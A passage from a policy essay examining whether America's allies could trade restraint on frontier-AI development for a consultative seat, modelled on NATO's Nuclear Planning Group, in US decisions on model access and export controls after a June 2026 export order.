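McNamara's Special Committee also began with working groups, and one of them became the NPG. The group on technology security could conceivably develop similarly, since the declaration's definition of sensitive technologies seems wide enough to include AI models. But none of the five subjects now listed is the release of new models or the question of which foreigners may use them.

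Under the declaration, the allies agree to work together to protect sensitive technologies, many of which are American, but receive no promise that they can use the best ones, including frontier models. Their commitment is light, since the document imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). By early December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) was asking how the governments would finance and monitor the plans, which include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

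### Did anyone get a say?

| When (2026) | What happened | Who decided | What allies received |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early June | Selected partners got Mythos | Anthropic | Use, for some organizations; testing, for Britain and a few others |
| 12 June | Export order | Commerce Department | Nothing; they lost the use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned to "certain trusted partners" | Commerce Department | Nothing at first |
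| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Commerce Department | Use |
| By 10 September | ENISA got Mythos 5 | Anthropic, probably with Washington's approval | Use, for one EU agency |
| September | Request to test in the United States first | White House | Nothing; Britain lost early testing |
| October | Reported reversal | Trump administration | Possible early testing, if companies offer it to Britain |
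| November | San Francisco Declaration | Ten governments | A part in supply-chain policy |

No ally in these cases had a recognized right to be heard before Washington granted, delayed or withdrew access to a model. Allies did have some informal influence. Their complaints at Évian came two weeks before the government lifted its controls, and the administration apparently changed its mind about Britain within three weeks of the news coming out. But Anthropic was also negotiating with the administration in June, and it had American customers who wanted their models back. The allied complaints may have helped end the controls, or they may have had little to do with it.

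Allies got little systematic information about the newest American models. No one has reported an American briefing for allies comparable to McNamara's on warheads, so governments presumably learned mostly by testing the models or talking to the companies.

Wider forums let governments speak about AI but give them no leverage over American decisions on access. Any government could speak at a UN dialogue on AI in the summer. The dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of preparation, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Brookings reports that the United States took part at the working level.

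### Allied plans to build their own models

Several capable allies were funding their own AI well before the June order. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion in investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centers large enough to train the most advanced models. Canada had launched a C$2 billion program for domestic computing power two months earlier. Britain promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, and in August 2025 South Korea picked five teams to develop national models.

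Private investors also backed European AI. In September 2025 the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is meant to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology.

These figures cannot simply be added up. The €200 billion is a target for public and private investment across AI, most of it for things other than training a frontier model, and a computing center is of limited use without people who know how to build such a model. More importantly, all these commitments came before Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, so none can be a reaction to the export order. The allies already wanted some independence, and the order strengthened their case for it.

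Allied governments have kept asking for American models. Stanciuc writes that before the Ankara summit, European governments were demanding access while building their own defense AI. Canada backed a US-led coalition at Évian four months after starting its alliance with Germany.

So far, Washington has not asked these countries to give up anything like a national frontier model. American officials in the 1960s worried that West Germany would build a bomb, whereas in 2026 the Trump administration was criticizing Europe for not having a strong AI industry of its own.

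## Whether a say in frontier-AI decisions could buy restraint

West Germany's restraint was easy to define. The country would not make or own nuclear weapons, alone or with others. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. An ally could promise not to train models above an agreed size, or not to publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that anyone could use to run it. It could also promise not to export advanced chips or the tools for making them, or not to withhold supplies that American developers need. Each promise would count as restraint only if the ally could do what it was promising not to do.

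| Promise | Allies that could break it | What Washington would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train above an agreed limit | None alone; perhaps a European-led coalition after several years | Fewer frontier developers to compete with or worry about |
| Not to release weights | France, Canada, South Korea and others whose companies train models | Less competition from free models, and less misuse |
| Not to export chips or chip-making tools to certain buyers | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | A longer lead over China |
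| Not to withhold supplies from the United States | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | A secure supply of chips for American developers |

A limit on training is closest to what West Germany accepted, and at present it would cost the allies little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model while someone is creating it. Only the United States and China fall outside that definition. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American.)

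The limit would also soon be out of date. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives 10^26 arithmetic operations as the usual 2024 threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run, and suggests that runs 2,000 times larger could be possible by 2030.

Companies in allied countries could release model weights today. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI and middle powers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the US government would probably dislike free models only four months behind the frontier, because they would undercut the companies selling exclusive ones. But an allied promise not to release weights would achieve little if Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

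The countries that supply AI hardware could give up the most. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) lists the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as dominating the hardware supply chain outside China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines that print the most advanced chips. Unlike West Germany, which gave up nuclear weapons it had never owned, the Netherlands would therefore be promising to limit a power it already has.

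### The bargain as an inequality

An ally should accept if the seat, together with assured access and American protection, is worth more to it than its own frontier program, after subtracting the cost and allowing for the risk. In symbols, it accepts if

S + qA + P > pV − C − R

On the left, S is the value of the seat itself, in information, influence and status. A is the value of using the best American models, and q is the chance that access will hold when the ally needs it. P is the American military protection the ally might lose by starting its own frontier program. On the right, V is the value of having a frontier developer at home, and p is the chance of getting one. C is the program's cost, and R is the damage from American economic pressure during the program.

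*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June export order, estimates C at roughly $500 billion over four years for a coalition of allies. More than half would pay for about 3 million top-end chips and the data centers to run them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Staff would cost $65 billion, because the coalition would have to hire researchers away from American companies and pay in cash what those companies pay in shares. Another $80 billion would go on what Leicht calls "a package of bribes", such as energy subsidies, to keep the support of voters and industry. He warns that his computing figures "might be off by a lot".

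In the example below, only the $500 billion comes from Leicht. The other numbers are invented for illustration. In billions of dollars, S is 10, A is 300, P is 30, V is 1,400 and R is 50.

| Situation | q | p | Bargain | Own program | Ally's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access looks reliable | 90% | 50% | 310 | 150 | Accept |
| Washington has just cut off access | 30% | 50% | 130 | 150 | Build |
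| Same, but the seat brings advance notice and a hearing | 50% | 50% | 190 | 150 | Accept |
| Washington has just cut off access, and the ally's program would probably fail | 30% | 30% | 130 | −130 | Do not build |

A sudden loss of access lowers q, the ally's estimate of the chance that its access will hold. With these numbers, the ally accepts the bargain as long as q is above 37 percent. One cut-off could push q below that, especially if the ally expects more. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June directive may be just the start.

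The seat changes the ally's decision only when it makes access more reliable. If access already looks safe, the ally has no reason to build. If its own program would probably fail, it won't build even after a cut-off. Between these cases, the seat's own value of $10 billion is too small to change the decision, but raising q from 30 to 50 percent is worth $60 billion, which is enough. Other numbers would move these thresholds, but a seat that left access as uncertain as before would still have to be very valuable in itself to change the decision.

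Leicht thinks his coalition project will probably fail, writing that "in the real world, none of this will happen." guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that the price will become an argument for doing nothing. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier AI together, as European countries built Airbus, though it estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power. If Leicht is right, Washington already has the allies' restraint on training and does not need to offer them anything for it, much as it did not need to bargain West Germany out of a bomb program in 1967.

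A supplier such as the Netherlands could stop shipping EUV machines without spending $500 billion, although ASML would lose sales and Washington would retaliate. In Leicht's plan, the coalition would threaten to withhold these machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if Washington blocked its chip purchases. He calls this a "coercion shield" and expects the chipmaker Nvidia, which depends on those supplies, to argue the coalition's case in Washington. He also considers it risky, because the allies would be using their best leverage on one project. If a seat leads allies to show any restraint in the next few years, it will probably be in using this kind of leverage.

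### Whether allies have a better option

How much an ally needs a seat depends on how far the best American models are ahead of the alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium" and combines it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

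A seat would be worth most in Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap between the leading models and the rest is large. One company or a few develop systems that nobody can easily copy, and Washington has the motive and the means to restrict them. But the same analysis recommends that allies find chokepoints in the supply chain, because that leverage helps in almost every future and most of all in the dangerous ones. If the Netherlands or South Korea promised not to use its leverage in exchange for a seat, it would give up its best protection just when it was most likely to need it. A seat is worth much less where the gap is small, because allies can use cheaper models.

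Brookings assumes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but thinks that middle powers together can keep real technological agency, including a choice between the two suppliers. Allies could keep that agency and also have a say in frontier-AI decisions, unless Washington demands in return that they use only American models.

Leicht has gone back and forth on how far allies can rely on American AI. In *Import Imperatives* (February 2026), he explained why they should buy it. By May, in *Cut Off*, he expected access to become scarce and selective. In *The Moonshot*, he still prefers access deals and mutual dependence to a rival program, but concedes that no economic incentive "truly binds this sort of administration".

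In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra attacks Leicht's later essay *Alliance Engine* by name. By her account, Leicht wants Europe to combine its factories and industrial data with American models and use the resulting dependence as leverage. Caffarra replies in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on having other options, and that a factory has none once it runs on one company's model and infrastructure. She adds that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable, and that Europe has already made this mistake with search engines and app stores. She also thinks open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are now so close to frontier models that Europe need not give up anything for access to the frontier.

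Leicht responds to the last point that followers may fall behind again. If Washington withholds the best models, competitors cannot learn from their outputs, and the leading companies will use those models to speed up their own research. Both views may be right about different uses. A factory can probably manage with a model that is months old, but a power company trying to find its software flaws before an attacker does may not be able to wait that long.

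They are closer on contracts than they seem, since neither relies on an American promise alone. Caffarra's argument about outside options also applies to a seat in frontier-AI decisions, because an ally that gave up its alternatives in exchange would have little to bargain with once it had the seat.

### The West German conditions

Bonn depended on the United States for protection, and so do most of the allies that matter for AI. Leicht therefore doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a rival program, and thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are more likely to. But dependence can also make a country want to leave. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, says his country does not want to rely on large American cloud companies. Avoiding that reliance is expensive. Meta alone is investing C$13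 billion in one data center in Alberta, more than six times the federal government's C$2 billion computing program.

West Germany was also bound by its 1954 pledge, and no ally has made a similar pledge on AI. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest, but its commitments are light. An ally would therefore have to accept a new limit in return for a say, which is harder than accepting compensation for an existing one.

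In 1966 Bonn had no better alternatives left, because nobody would build the joint fleet. In AI, America's allies still have several: Chinese open-weight models, European companies that trail the frontier, and a joint program that is unlikely but still possible. They will run out of better alternatives only if the American lead grows.

A government could easily show voters that it had a seat. It is less clear that the seat would bring much status, because prestige in AI also comes from having successful companies, and allies can seek it in other ways. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, a role that would not require an American invitation.

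Washington could supply useful information, such as the results of its tests, but it might not be willing to. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarizes, found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust because each side risks exposing secrets. The United States had that trust with Britain's AI Security Institute until September 2026, and may have restored it since.

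### Where AI differs from warheads

Hatz finds that critics of the nuclear analogy tend to make the same objections: AI is general-purpose software, private companies build it, it changes fast, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and governments disagree about its dangers. Most of these objections would also apply to giving allies a say in frontier-AI decisions.

McNamara could tell allies how many warheads were in Europe because his government owned them all. An American official today cannot promise that Anthropic will sell a model to a German hospital. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules. But the June order showed that Washington can overrule a company in an evening. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* accepts that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. A committee of governments could discuss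 the decisions governments make, including export orders, requests to delay testing, and lists of approved partners. Company executives could brief it, as generals briefed McNamara's working group.

AI also has great civilian value. A seat in planning would not help a hospital that had lost access to its model, so allies would also need an access agreement. Zelikow and colleagues describe, but do not yet endorse, an AI version of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up military uses. Leading countries would share safe AI systems with others that accepted safeguards. The exchange would be harder to arrange for AI because a reactor is not itself a weapon, while a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's.

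Inspectors can't count models as McNamara counted warheads, because a model is a file that anyone can copy, but they could count chips. Belfield points out that only one to three companies control many steps in the AI supply chain, while each item on the control list for nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Mauricio Baker, in a study included in Hatz's review, concludes that focusing on chips could make verification about as hard as it has been for nuclear weapons. But according to another study in the review, chips give off no radiation, and nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a model's weights. Inspectors could therefore probably detect a 5-gigawatt training program, but they would be much less likely to catch an ally that had quietly copied someone else's model.

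AI may also advance faster than any committee can make decisions. The NPG took two and a half years from its first meeting to approve its guidelines on first use. In 2026 Anthropic had a successor to Mythos 5 within about three months. Ministers could keep up by agreeing on rules in advance, such as what happens when a model passes a certain test for cyberattacks, and leaving officials to apply them within hours. This would help with orders like the one in June, but not much if models developed dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

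Finally, no treaty defines the restraint that states would accept in return for a say. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty signed by NATO's members and China. He expects the great powers to comply mainly out of fear for their reputations, and examines how the limits might end, since permanent ones would forgo too many benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an executive council that would start with the United States and China and might later add states with specific leverage over AI.

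Allies do not have to wait for such a treaty, since Adenauer made his pledge fourteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A group of allies could define a limit, promise to keep it for a few years, and revise it. But China would not be bound, so the allies would hold back while a rival went ahead.

### What existing proposals offer

Under Belfield's allied partnership, allies would have more than a say in decisions, because they would train frontier models with the United States at secure sites. The partnership would start with a pilot project and later absorb other programs. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join, and an accompanying treaty would stop countries without certified regulation from importing those chips. In the terms of the 1960s, this is a hardware solution, closer to the MLF than to the NPG.

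Zelikow and colleagues propose a small "coalition for AI defense", built on the work of the American and British safety institutes. Its members would study what hostile states or terrorists could do with advanced AI and develop countermeasures, but would not regulate companies. A wider group of suppliers could control key hardware. The plan would give allies much of the information they need, but no right to be heard before Washington restricted a model.

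Their paper describes the long American argument over sharing nuclear knowledge and notes that France and West Germany were the most important cases after Britain. It then goes from the Kennedy administration's retreat from sharing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without mentioning the NPG, which was created in between. Leicht made a similar comparison in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* in 2025, reminding allies how hard it had been to get nuclear sharing.

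None of these proposals would create an NPG for AI. Hatz's account of 43 works contains no such proposal either. It covers the International Atomic Energy Agency, the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, arms control treaties and the CERN laboratory, but not consultation among allies. An NPG for AI would be an unfamiliar policy, but Hatz argues that nuclear history makes such policies easier to discuss and supplies concepts and warnings, so it can be useful even where AI is different.

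Her review also cites RAND researchers, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Allies might say the same of a committee that asked them not to build frontier AI and gave them only briefings in return.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* raises a broader objection to closed groups in criticizing a coalition that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed. A pathogen designed with AI, or a system that escaped human control, would threaten both members and outsiders. A committee of allies could not solve that problem and would be a poor substitute for talks that included China.

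### A sketch of a consultation body

A body for AI could start with eight seats, about as many as the NPG had. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have permanent seats, and Canada and Australia would share the eighth. These members would include the main suppliers and most of the countries that might lead a rival program. The European Commission could attend without a seat. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but its diplomatic position would probably require separate talks.

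Members would need a published standard for choosing which foreign organizations get early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that Washington's "trusted partner" label has no established criteria. It describes a proposal for the American standards agency to publish criteria based on what an organization does, so that a hospital network or power grid could qualify regardless of its location.

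The United States would tell members what its tests had found about a new model's dangerous abilities, when it expected allies to get the model, and what flaws the model had found in their systems. It would also have to consult them before doing any of the following:

- cutting off or delaying foreign access to a model
- changing the rules for early access
- restricting chip exports to a member
- asking a company not to let an ally test its model

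In an emergency Washington could act first, but would have to explain itself within a day and meet the others within two.

Nobody would have a veto. As under NATO's 1968 rule, special weight would go to the views of certain countries, namely those that use the model in essential services, host the data centers running it, or supply parts American developers cannot replace.

In return, allies would promise for three years not to fund training above an agreed limit outside a joint project, and not to release the weights of models above that limit. They would also coordinate chip and tool exports and keep supplying American developers. These promises would lapse if Washington cut off a member for more than thirty days without the group's agreement. That clause is an answer to Caffarra, because allies would keep their outside options and Washington would lose something if it broke its word, without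 a court having to enforce a contract. The clause would be credible only if allies kept enough researchers and computing power to start a program if they needed to.

Washington has little obvious reason to agree. It would lose some freedom of action and risk leaks, and it mostly has the restraint on training that it would get in return. Its best reasons would be secure supplies and tighter control over exports to China. The United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), so it needs something from its allies. The Trump administration may still prefer to bargain with them one at a time.

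### The June 2026 order under such a body

Suppose the body had existed on Friday, 12 June, when the export order went out. If officials thought the order could wait a few days, they would have had to consult first. British testers, who already knew Fable's safeguards well, could have told them how serious the newly discovered weakness was. Other members could have asked Washington to exempt hospitals, power companies and government agencies, or to limit the order to Fable, the model with the reported weakness.

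If officials thought the order could not wait, it would have gone out that evening anyway. Washington would then have had to give members an explanation by Saturday and a meeting by Sunday. In fact, allied diplomats raised the matter at the Évian summit on Monday. An emergency meeting would have let them raise it only a day earlier, though they would have arrived at the summit knowing what the problem was.

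A duty to notify seven governments might have helped more before the order was signed than after. Leicht believes that the US government wanted to deal with a domestic security problem, chose export controls because they were quick, and never seriously considered the effect on allies. If so, the duty might have made someone in Washington ask whether the order had to cover those seven countries. It would have made less difference if officials had already thought about the allies and decided to cut them off.

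The body would also have discussed who regained access first. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called for an end to the restrictions within a week. Special weight would have given foreign power and water companies a case for regaining Mythos among the first, but Washington could have refused.

Losing Fable would not have freed the allies from their promises, because it was back after nineteen days, but a longer cut-off of Mythos could have. Commerce officials would have known when the allies would be freed, and Dutch and South Korean ministers could have reminded them of the date.

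This version would not have stopped a president determined to keep the models in the United States. An article in Lawfare argued at the time that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to write a proper legal framework. That law could include a duty to consult allies. Without such a law, a president could drop the duty at any time.
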